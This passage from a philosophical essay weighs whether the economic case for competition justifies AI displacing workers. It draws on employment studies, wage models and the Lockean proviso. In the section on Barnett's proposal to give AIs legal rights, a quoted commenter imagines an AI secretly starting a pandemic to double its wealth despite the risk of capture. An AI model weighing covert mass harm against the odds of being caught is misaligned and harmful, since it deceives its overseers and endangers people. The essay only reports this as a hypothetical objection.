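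The findings apply less well to the freelance translator. Her rates fall and her clients leave gradually, without a layoff, so she may have time to adjust but no clear moment to start looking for other work. The findings apply least well to a new graduate. The workers in these studies had years of service, and part of what they lost was probably the advantages they had built up with one employer. A graduate who never gets a first job loses the chance to build up those advantages, and studies of long-serving workers can't measure that loss.

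Imports ruined particular towns, and workers there could at least consider moving. Office work is spread more widely, so AI seems less likely to ruin one town while its neighbours prosper, but people whose trade it takes over would have fewer unaffected places to go.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could do the tasks involved. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had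 kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment rose by about 6% across the sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. Companies were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which produced the study, reports the opposite pattern among home health aides, whose physical and personal work AI hardly affects. The youngest aides have gained more jobs than any older group.

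Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, with no similar decline where they mostly get help. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

The study doesn't claim to have proved that AI caused the decline. Some of the differences between exposed and unexposed occupations predate ChatGPT, and the gap is wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. In one comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. When the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to about 9 points. Perhaps employers wanted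 fewer graduates for some other reason. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books and courses, so one would also expect it to do the most damage to graduate jobs. The adjustment may therefore remove part of AI's effect.

The evidence from Denmark is very different. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024 the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did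 not hire fewer people, young or old, than other workplaces.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that young Danes were losing ground in occupations exposed to AI, much as young Americans were. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted AI. This counts against the simplest explanation, that companies adopt AI and then stop hiring junior staff, at least up to the end of 2024.

The Danish evidence doesn't fully rule out harm to workers from AI, because comparing adopters with other firms would miss any effect that reached both. A company that uses no AI may lose orders because its customers now do the work themselves with a chatbot, or it may put off hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon. Translators are not among the 11 occupations studied, but a translator's income, for example, depends much more on whether her clients use AI than on whether she does. The Danish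 data also end before companies could give AI agents projects lasting several hours, and the American shortfall has grown since then. Finally, a study of pay among employed people will find a smaller effect than one that counts people who were never hired.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group rises every June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market. In 2026 it rose no more than usual, and it did not increase significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant jump.

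This is reassuring about unemployment but less so about careers. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed. If Nye is right that displacement mostly means worse jobs, the unemployment rate is a poor measure of it. The survey is also much smaller than the payroll data, so a moderate effect on a narrow age group is hard to detect.

Economists at the regional Federal Reserve banks have studied how long people take to find work. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. This is because people take longer to find new jobs, not because more of them are leaving old ones. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) describes exposure to AI as an important factor but not a dominant one. It finds that less exposed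 workers account for about half of the overall fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023, so something else must also be making it harder to find work.

Higher interest rates are an obvious possible cause of the loss of entry-level jobs, because expensive borrowing discourages companies from expanding. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), a staffing firm in the Boston area told the Federal Reserve that some larger companies had laid people off to cut costs, not because of AI. But another firm, in IT services, said it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. Employment figures alone would not show these different reasons.

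Studies of the whole economy leave the same doubt. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that puts American white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the trend from 2005 to 2019. The report's researchers think companies never filled most of the missing jobs in the first place. The estimate assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace, and the researchers acknowledge that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment.

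Judging by the evidence, AI has probably kept some young Americans out of some occupations, but it has not yet put people out of work on a large scale. A 23-year-old who sends out two hundred applications can't know whether AI kept her from getting a job, or which job it was. On the counterfactual account, AI still harmed her if she would have been hired without it, because she is worse off as a result. On Raz's account, which ties harm to a lack of adequate options, she has suffered little harm if a different career is open to her, but a good deal if most of the careers she could pursue lack entry-level jobs.

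### Achievement

A new job or a generous pension could replace the translator's income and still leave her without something she cared about. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation threatens it. An achievement is, roughly, a worthwhile result that a person brings about by their own skill and effort. If a machine produces the result while the worker supervises, the result may be better, but the worker can take little credit for it.

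Danaher and Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for cases in which a machine does something good and no human seems to deserve the praise. The name plays on the "responsibility gap" that worries many philosophers, in which a machine injures someone and no human seems to deserve the blame.

The argument fits translators who now correct machine drafts. A translator who finds an English voice for a difficult novel achieves something she would not achieve by only correcting a machine's version, however good the final text. Still, correcting a draft can take great skill, and a surgeon achieves no less for using a scanner and anaesthetic. How much people achieve depends on how much of the difficult work is left to them. In the Danish survey, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools reported gains in quality, creativity and job satisfaction, as well as time savings. But these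 people still had their jobs, and the chatbots of 2024 left most of the difficult work to them.

Danaher and Nyholm's argument is about people who do less of the work or none of it. It doesn't obviously apply to people who still do all of it, but do it worse than a machine. Board games are the best place to look for the effect of being outperformed alone, because no one has to stop playing when a computer gets better.

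In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. Most professionals kept playing. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after AI had overtaken them. They also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past. So they do not seem to be merely copying AI, although some of the improvement may well come from studying its openings.

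Both results can be true, because a player can play better than ever and enjoy it less. Lee's complaint was never that his play would suffer.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, draw hope from chess. No grandmaster has been able to beat the best programs for decades, yet people play as eagerly as ever, and they use the programs to train and to explore old openings. Klowden and Tao suggest that people should think about intelligence as they came to think about the Earth after Copernicus. People learned that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, but they still cared about it more than about any other planet.

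But chess is a favourable case because spectators pay to watch two people compete, which they can still do when machines play better. The translator's clients pay for a text, so once a machine supplies it, they have no further reason to pay her.

A proof shows that a mathematical statement is true, but mathematicians also want to learn why it is true, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. Klowden and Tao worry about AI proofs that pass every formal check but teach the reader very little. They call such proofs "odorless", because experienced mathematicians use something like a sense of smell to judge an argument before checking it line by line. They expect people to spend less effort on proving things and more on choosing questions, explaining results and working out which ideas matter. In March 2026, they thought that an AI working entirely alone could not yet settle deep conjectures.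 AI has since proved major results, so mathematicians are already having to shift their effort in this way.

If the aim of mathematics is understanding, people can still gain plenty of it from a theorem that a machine has proved. But Klowden and Tao expect machines to lag at the softer parts of mathematics because these are hard to check automatically and leave little data to train on. Those are practical obstacles that engineers may overcome.

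Machines can also make it harder for newcomers to earn a reputation. Klowden and Tao mention another mathematician's comparison of reputation to money. Mathematicians earn it by proving hard theorems, and only then can they spend it on conjectures and speculation that others will take seriously. When machines take over the proofs, someone who already has a reputation can turn to big questions, but a doctoral student has no reputation yet and has lost the usual way of earning one. She is in much the same position as a young programmer whom nobody will hire without experience.

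### Is it a harm to be surpassed?

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150. Nobody else there can sink more than one, and everyone, including him, thinks he is very good. Then Jerry West, one of the best players in America, arrives.

One answer is that the man has only suffered a disappointment. He shoots as well as he did the day before, and has lost only a flattering belief that was true because the village was small. If being surpassed were a harm, talented people would constantly harm others just by being good at things, and most of us would be harmed, since nearly everyone is worse than somebody at what they do best. People also seem able to ignore machines when they compare themselves, as sprinters do with cars.

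John Rawls gives this answer some support. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he treated self-respect as perhaps the most important good that a just society can secure for its members, and he thought that people can hardly keep it unless others value what they do. But he thought it was normally enough to belong to a group whose members appreciate one's efforts, even if one doesn't excel by any absolute standard. A village team or a chess club can provide that even when machines outperform its members.

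The other answer is that being surpassed sets back real interests, and that the sadness is only a sign of this. Some of the things people want are partly a matter of rank. Younger players may have come to the village player for advice, and he loses that position once they have a better player to ask. Other people have projects that can succeed only once. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a conjecture loses the chance to settle it when a machine settles it first, and understanding the machine's proof won't give that chance back. A human rival could have done the same to her, but this shows only that human rivals can set back her interests too.

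Nozick thought that people protect their self-esteem by finding other things to be good at. The man in the village might take up carving, or turn out to be the best storyteller. This works when the rival is Jerry West, who can't be better than everyone at everything. It would work less well against AI systems that overtook people in one field after another. Switching would be hardest for people who had already done it once, like the gifted interpreter who gave up her trade.

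The first answer seems right about rank alone. Falling in a ranking is hard to count as a serious loss if it doesn't affect what someone can do or how others treat them. But the people who value an adult's efforts are often their coworkers, and a displaced worker loses them along with the wage. Rawls's test is then much harder to pass than the chess club example suggests, because the worker needs to find both another source of income and other people who have some use for what they can do.

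## Whether the competition defence covers AI

Defenders of competition usually assume that people who lose out can find other decent work, benefit as buyers when other sellers compete, and face rivals who must follow the same rules. They also assume that the losses will be temporary and spread across the economy. All these assumptions could be false even if an AI company deals honestly with everyone, because whether they hold depends on how much AI can do and what it costs.

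### What sets the wage of someone AI can replace

Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a competent translator's work for $39 of computing. A client who cares only about the result won't pay the translator more than $39 for that hour. If she charges $30, she keeps the work. Now suppose the computing cost falls 13-fold in a year, to $3. She must then work for $3 an hour or less, or find something else to do.

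The 13-fold figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at the slower rate, $3 would fall to about 64 cents in another year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold.

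But finishing a job takes more than answering test questions. If checking each hour's worth of machine translation takes $12 of a person's time, the total cost falls only from $51 to $15, and it can't fall below $12 until checking gets cheaper too. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr added that AI companies make large losses, so investors are paying for part of the fall in price. For both reasons, the cost of real work probably falls more slowly than 13-fold a year, but it still limits what the translator can charge, and that limit is falling.

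Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a general theory of wages on this ceiling. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that people will eventually learn how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. This is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the long run, a worker's wage is then at most

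W = A × C,

where A is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce, and C is the number of units needed to replicate the most computing-intensive work she can do.

If replicating an hour of her translation takes $3 of computing, but replicating an hour of her nursing would take $30, she should become a nurse, and her wage ceiling is $30. So the ceiling applies to the jobs she could move to as well as to her present one. Kogelmann and Carroll suggested that Ann, the ruined apple seller, might retrain in medicine or data analysis. On Restrepo's theory, retraining would help her only while those jobs take a lot of computing to replicate.

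Restrepo stresses that wages would not fall to zero, since anyone who does a job frees computing power for other uses. In his model, the computing power needed to do a worker's job (C) stops falling once AI methods are as good as they can get, so wages eventually level off. But the model doesn't guarantee that any particular worker could live on that wage.

### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

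The best-known reply is that people can be worse than AI at everything and still have well-paid jobs. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose that in an hour, a unit of computing power can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 worth of care in an hour. Whoever owns the computing power should use it for engineering, because using it for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000. So the doctor keeps her job, although AI is five times better at it. She has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that she gives up less than AI does by practising it.

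Restrepo answers that a very large trading partner doesn't have to specialise. To adapt Smith's example, suppose companies build so many data centres that the next hour of engineering is worth only $800. The next unit of computing power then earns more in the clinic, so AI starts seeing patients. From then on the doctor can charge no more than it costs AI to provide care as good as hers.

Smith thinks the value of AI's best uses would rise instead, because the more AI produces, the richer people become and the more they spend on what it does best. Restrepo's model doesn't support this. A growing economy needs more of many things, including food, energy and transport, so adding only engineers would make no sense. As AI spreads into all this work, the value of an extra unit of computing power settles at a constant level. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, another reply to Smith,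 objects more generally that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations very different from those economists designed it for.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, but the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The scarcity of computing power may therefore protect people only for a while.

Smith later made clear that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without limiting them. Computing power is such a limit, because people don't need it to think. But they also need energy and land, and if data centre owners bid up the price of both far enough, people might be unable to afford fuel or food. Smith therefore favours laws that limit how much of these resources data centres can use.

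### Work that resists automation

The ceiling matters less if AI never learns to do some kinds of work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing they take. Machines can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. Since the economy needs all the tasks, cheap machine work makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable, which raises wages. But automation also crowds workers into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually labour is no scarcer than capital, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns. With K units of capital and L units of labour, this happens once machines can do a share of tasks equal to

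K / (K + L).

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the wage starts at 1 when nothing is automated and climbs to nearly 7 by the time machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, back to its lowest point of 1, when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. The lowest point is at 10/11 because the example has ten units of capital for each unit of labour.

Investment can delay or reverse the fall, because more capital makes labour scarce again. Wages can rise forever if enough hard tasks always remain, but if machines eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these scenarios, puts the start of the collapse in year 3 if full automation takes five years. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that takes over much of office work but leaves many harder tasks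 to people. In that simulation, wages collapse and later recover as investment catches up.

People could also decide to keep some jobs for themselves, such as priest and judge, even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". With enough of them, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible.

It is hard to know how much human work people will insist on. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and a medical system that uses vast computing power for a single diagnosis. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from such a system because it lacked the human touch. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to him in *Discussion* with the counterexample of sport, where spectators pay partly to see human struggle. The popularity of human chess suggests they are right, but few people can earn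 a living from sport.

Restrepo expects people to keep some other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, because these would pay too little for automating them to be worth the computing power. Pay would be low because the economy can grow without much more of this work and many people are available to do it. The jobs might still be pleasant and familiar.

Thompson and colleagues also think that full automation may come slowly. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the machines' costs halved every year. Language models have become cheaper much faster than that, but a low price helps an employer only if the work is good enough. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard for employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

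### What the losers gain as buyers

The translator is also a buyer, and competition among other sellers saves her money. Suppose she used to earn and spend $40,000 a year, and AI cuts the price of half the things she buys by a fifth. She would save $4,000 on her old budget, enough to make up for a 10% pay cut. But the Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning 25% less than expected six years later. To make up for a loss like that, prices would have to fall much further, or fall on nearly everything she buys.

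With near-total automation, they might. If machines made almost everything for a thirteenth of the old cost, even $3 an hour would buy a good deal. Restrepo offers a proof that workers as a group can't earn less in an AGI economy than they did before automation. They could always move together to a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. In a competitive economy, which makes the best use of everyone's work, their work must be worth at least as much outside the zone.

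The proof does not rule out large losses. It covers only total wages, so some workers could gain while many others lost. It also compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power at all, whereas today's workers already use computers and earn more because of them. Thompson and colleagues therefore think it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage after full automation is as high as it was with no automation, which is all that Restrepo's proof guarantees, but 85% below its peak.

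People in a zone without AI would also have to compete with data centres for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument for wages fails if such resources are scarce. He replies that AI would help to expand the supply, and that people own these resources just as they own their labour. But people own them very unequally, and many own no land. Restrepo also expects almost all income to go eventually to the owners of computing power, even if wages hold up. So the translator's gain would depend mostly on what she owned, or on what the owners shared with her.

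### A right against AI competitors

Kogelmann and Carroll argue that nobody can have a right to face no competition, because Ann would violate other sellers' right by selling apples herself. This objection doesn't apply to a narrower right that nobody sell machine labour in competition with one's own work. A translator wouldn't violate this right by competing with other translators, and everyone could hold it at once, including the people who build AI. Cyclists have a similar right in a race, where all of them may try to win but none may use a motor.

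Avoiding the objection doesn't show that people have a right against AI competitors, though. Everyone could just as consistently have a right against competitors who sell pears, and hand-loom weavers could have claimed one against power looms. A right must also be important enough to justify the burden it puts on other people, and a right against AI competitors would put a heavy burden on them. An immigrant who can't read a letter from the hospital and can't afford a translator would have to go without a translation. The translator's interest in keeping her trade doesn't seem strong enough to justify that as long as she can find other decent work.

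If AI left someone with no decent way to earn a living, a weaker right would be more plausible: a right to some adequate way of earning one. Kogelmann and Carroll would say that the state, not the company that outcompeted her, owes her this. But the state would find it much harder to provide useful jobs if machines did almost everything better. It could reserve some work for people or slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could bring workers significant gains, though society would give up a growing share of output.

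Equal rules also matter less if one side has no chance of winning. The translator is allowed to use AI, just as her rivals are, and she can compete with other people on fair terms as long as she does better work with AI than AI does alone. Once she adds nothing to the result, being allowed to use AI doesn't help her.

### Choosing who can take part

Even a narrow right against AI rests on the assumption that people earn their place in society by selling their work. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan raised the more basic question of how a society should decide what people must be able to do to take part in it. He was writing about genetic medicine in *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* (1996), and he developed the argument with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler in *From Chance to Choice* (2000).

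Arneson (2002), in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, explains and criticises the argument. The argument begins with Wikler's observation that whether someone is disabled depends on how well their traits fit the way their society cooperates. In a society without writing, for instance, severe dyslexia would be no obstacle. Every society has a dominant scheme of cooperation, which determines the abilities people need to take full part in its economy, government and schools. People create these schemes and can change them, so when they choose a scheme they also partly choose who can take part.

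People who might be left out have an interest in a scheme they can join, because taking part gives them the standing of equals. But everyone also has what Buchanan and his co-authors call a "maximizing interest", an interest in the most productive and rewarding scheme they can take part in effectively. The book doesn't settle how to balance these interests, but it tentatively suggests first bringing as many people as possible up to a good enough level of participation, and only then giving productivity more weight.

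Buchanan and his co-authors did not apply this argument to AI, but one can extend it. When companies reorganise their work around AI agents, they change the abilities people need to earn a living. The translator could lose her place in the economy while keeping all her abilities. She would be more like someone whose club has switched to a sport she can't play than someone who has lost a match. The competition defence can justify her losing under a given set of rules, but it can't by itself justify the choice of rules. The maximizing interest can't justify that choice to her either, because it is an interest in schemes a person can take part in. She may still have an interest in the goods a more productive economy would make.

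Arneson doubts that any society chooses its scheme all at once. He thinks societies make many small decisions and can offset the harm from one by changing something else. He also rejects a special threshold of participation, since getting a few people over it might require enormous sacrifices from everyone else. He would compare how well people's lives go overall and give extra weight to gains for the worst off. On that view, a translator with a generous income and plenty to do might be better off outside the labour market than in it.

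Arneson's view makes it easier to say what would compensate her, but his point about small decisions fits a translation agency that buys AI software better than it fits the leading developers. The agency isn't trying to change the whole economy. OpenAI's 2018 charter, however, commits the company to trying to build AGI, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company with that aim can't plausibly say it is only competing for a share of the translation market.

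### AI as one more rival

Others think AI changes less than this suggests, since people have always had to live with rivals better than themselves. Matthew Barnett goes further in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposing that AI agents get some of the legal rights of adults, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, once they can plan and act for themselves. His main reason is practical. If an AI about as capable as a person cared only about making paperclips, it could do so openly if it could own property and trade, while stealing would risk getting it imprisoned or switched off. Barnett also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties fight because bargaining fails, not only because they want different things.

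If Barnett is right, AIs could become competitors who have the same basic economic rights as people and obey the same laws. A right to be protected from their competition would then look more like a guild's rule against foreigners than a ban on motors in cycling. Barnett thinks it is arbitrary to put human preferences above those of equally sophisticated AIs. Today's systems are not much like the competitors he describes, because companies own them and keep the income they generate.

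A commenter on Barnett's post doubted that AIs would obey the law so readily. The commenter argued that people mostly obey it because they badly want to fit in with others, and AIs may not. An AI that expected to double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic might well do it, even with a 40% chance of getting caught. Bargaining wouldn't solve the problem, because offering not to start a pandemic in return for money would be extortion. Barnett accepts that some AIs would have aims that no legal system could satisfy, but he expects them to be a small minority.

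Even if Barnett is right about this, honest trade guarantees people only the market price of what they have to sell. An honest AI that works for $3 an hour limits the translator's wage as much as a dishonest one. And if AIs kept their own earnings, the profits from their work would no longer go to people, except where AIs that cared about people chose to give them money.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), where he compared choosing which robots to live with to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant looks for capable, law-abiding people to trade with and doesn't worry much about their values. Once machines are far more capable than people, Hanson thought, the choice will be more like picking a country to retire to. Retired people have little work to offer, but they can live well among more capable people who respect their property.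 Hanson has also compared AIs to future generations. Each generation has had to make room for descendants who were more capable and had different values, and hardly anyone thinks that children wrong their parents by overtaking them.

The comparison with children is a good answer to someone who minds only being surpassed, but it is less comforting to someone who needs a wage. Children usually overtake their parents after the parents have had time to build a career and save for retirement. So far, AI seems to have mostly hurt people looking for their first jobs, who have had time for neither. Grown children also pay taxes that support the old, whereas AI helps displaced people only if its owners or governments share some of its earnings with them.

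The optimists' strongest evidence is the history of mechanisation. Smith points out that nearly everyone once farmed, that many later worked in factories, and that most now work in services. Machines took over one task after another, yet the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. New jobs kept appearing, from digital marketing to dance therapy, and people now do a far wider range of work than they did on farms. One would expect that range to have narrowed if machines had steadily left people with less to do.

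But some people can lose heavily while the median rises, as the Pennsylvania workers did during the same decades. The record is also a poor guide to what happens when machines can do nearly everything. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of all tasks and then collapse, so a worker would see no sign of trouble for most of the transition.

The usual warning is what happened to horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but after motor vehicles arrived, people had better uses for the city land and human care that horses needed. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, and Smith expects governments to step in long before AI leaves anyone starving. He is probably right, but people would then depend on politics rather than the market for their living.

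### Losses that arrive together

Kogelmann and Carroll play down market harms partly because such harms tend to fade quickly. They imagine one button that gives a poor Bolivian $100 next year and another that gives the same person $100 a year for fifty years, and note that there is much more reason to press the second. By the same reasoning, a loss that lasts for the rest of someone's career counts for much more than one that ends within a year.

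How long AI's effects last may depend on what holds automation back. If computing power is the main limit, Restrepo expects a gradual adjustment, in which a worker's pay dips while AI takes over one of her tasks and can recover as she moves to others. If the main limit is knowing how to automate the work, each breakthrough can cut pay suddenly. The breakthrough that automates the last task a worker can do always lowers her wage, because she has no other task to move to.

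Even a temporary loss can last too long for the people who suffer it. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation, wages recover only after investment catches up, and a 55-year-old may retire before then. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, until computing power becomes more valuable elsewhere. By then, medical schools would have shrunk and much of a generation of doctors would not have been trained.

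It also matters how many trades lose work at once. When one trade declines, its workers can look for jobs in others, and most of their neighbours still earn wages, spend them and pay taxes. A general-purpose model can displace workers in many trades at about the same time. A displaced translator may then have to compete with displaced copywriters and programmers for the same jobs.

### How far the defence reaches

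Judged by these conditions alone, the competition defence still covers much of the competition between AI and human workers in late 2026. Most people whom AI displaces can find other work, though some of it is worse. In the United States, employment has grown even in the occupations most exposed to AI, and models still can't do most whole jobs without help. Buyers gain, and workers can use much the same models as their competitors. The defence is weakest for young people who can't get a first job in their field and for specialists whose skill has become cheap everywhere. Retraining is a decent alternative only for those who can afford it, and even some of them may never earn as much again.

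Under near-total automation, the condition of decent alternatives would probably fail, because the wage ceiling would cover nearly every job. It might still hold if people reserved enough work for themselves, or if computing power stayed so expensive that people could undercut AI and still earn a good wage. Losses would be widespread, and there would be little reason to expect them to be temporary. Most people would have few means of competing, though the law might still give everyone the same freedom to do so. Even if prices were lower than ever, people without a wage would need another source of income to benefit.

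There is no obvious point between these cases where the defence stops applying. Since wages may keep rising until shortly before they collapse, a developer can't infer from a healthy labour market today that the defence will cover a system meant to do most of the work people do in that market.

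## Whether owning AI requires leaving others no worse off

A company can charge for an AI system's work only because it owns the system or has a right to use it. The competition defence therefore assumes that the winner has a just claim to what it sells. But many defenders of private property think such a claim is just only if taking or owning the thing leaves no one else worse off. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. If the proviso covers AI, a developer could owe something to the people it displaces even if it competed honestly.

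### Locke's condition and Nozick's weaker one

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke tried to explain how individuals could own parts of an earth that God had given to everyone. He argued that people own their labour and so come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". For example, someone who takes a long drink from a river does not injure the next person, who still has a whole river to drink from.

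Locke also thought that farming helped people who had no land. He estimated that ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, so a farmer who can live off ten in effect gives ninety to everyone else. In his view, even a day labourer in England was better fed, housed and clothed than a king in uncultivated America. But a landless labourer who eats well still has no land left to claim, so it is unclear whether he has "enough, and as good".

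Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considered an argument that a strict reading of the condition would rule out all permanent ownership. Suppose Zoe finds no land left to claim. Yusuf, who took the last plot, left her worse off, so his claim was invalid. But then Xavier, who took the plot before that, left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully claim, so Xavier's claim was invalid too. By the same reasoning, every earlier claim was invalid, back to the first farmer's.

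Nozick avoided the problem by weakening the condition. In his version, an owner must not leave others worse off by ending their free use of the thing, but their lost chance to become owners does not count. An owner who would otherwise breach the condition can meet it by compensating them. The condition also applies to later owners. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though he did not cause the drought.

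### Worse off than what?

Nozick admitted that he had not settled which baseline to use in judging whether people are worse off. But he said his baseline, roughly life without private property, was so low that the condition would matter only in a catastrophe or on a desert island.

Suppose a long-haul driver earned $50,000 last year. Self-driving trucks take over her routes, and she now earns $35,000 in a warehouse, though cheaper freight saves her $1,000 a year on what she buys. She is $14,000 a year worse off than before, but far better off than if nobody had ever owned land or machines, since she would then have no wage, heating or antibiotics. The owners of the driving software have breached the proviso if the right comparison is with her life before the trucks. If it is with a world without ownership, they have not, and would not have even if her pay had fallen to $10,000.

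Both baselines have awkward results. In *Enough and as Good*, Kogelmann and Ogden (2018) report the philosopher G. A. Cohen's complaint that the low baseline would seem to let one person take all the land and hire everyone else for slightly more than they could have got by hunting and gathering. The high baseline treats a worker's present income almost as her property. It would also have protected the men who hauled freight with horses, and the truck driver had a job only because trucks replaced them.

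One could instead compare the driver's situation with one in which self-driving trucks still exist but the public owns the software and shares the proceeds. She might do better under that arrangement than she does now, and her complaint would then be about how the gains are divided.

### Duncan's case for compensation

Duncan's *Intellectual Property and the Problem of Disruptive Innovations* gives a five-step argument that people who think we own our inventions because we own our labour must accept a large debt to displaced workers.

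1. People own their labour, so they own the inventions they create with it, provided that nobody is left significantly worse off.
2. Disruptive inventions put some people out of work, which leaves them significantly worse off.
3. The owners of such inventions therefore have no valid claim to them unless they adequately compensate those people.
4. The people who profit from the invention owe this compensation, and they owe it to those who lose by it.
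5. A basic income paid out of general taxes does not discharge the debt.

Duncan contrasts disruptive inventions with the Harry Potter books, which please their readers and don't affect anyone else. Digital cameras made photography cheaper but led to mass layoffs at Kodak and devastated the economy of Rochester, New York, where the company had concentrated its production. Self-driving vehicles could similarly put taxi and truck drivers out of work. Duncan thinks the owners of such inventions have obligations even to people whose labour only loses value, so the argument covers a translator whose rates have dropped.

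Duncan objects that the wrong people would pay for a basic income and that it would be too small. At the often proposed $1,000 a month, the driver would get $12,000 a year, $2,000 less than she lost. A tax on the profits of AI companies would deal with the first objection, but it wouldn't settle how much compensation is adequate.

Duncan doubts that any plausible theory could justify the technology industry's rewards if labour-based theories can't. That seems hasty, because many people defend patents and copyright simply as a way to encourage useful work. On their view, an invention can do enough good to justify its owner's rights even if it leaves some people worse off. They must still count the driver's loss, but they need not accept that the owner owes her anything.

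### What an invention takes from other people

Even people who accept labour-based theories can object that inventors take nothing from the common stock. *On water drinkers and magical springs* (Lambrecht 2015) examines two versions of this objection. The philosopher Adam Moore compares an author to Locke's river drinker, because the supply of possible ideas is practically infinite. Nozick argues that an inventor can't deprive people of something that would not otherwise exist. He imagines a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Patients who can't get the drug are no worse off than if he had never made it, and anyone else can still buy the chemicals.

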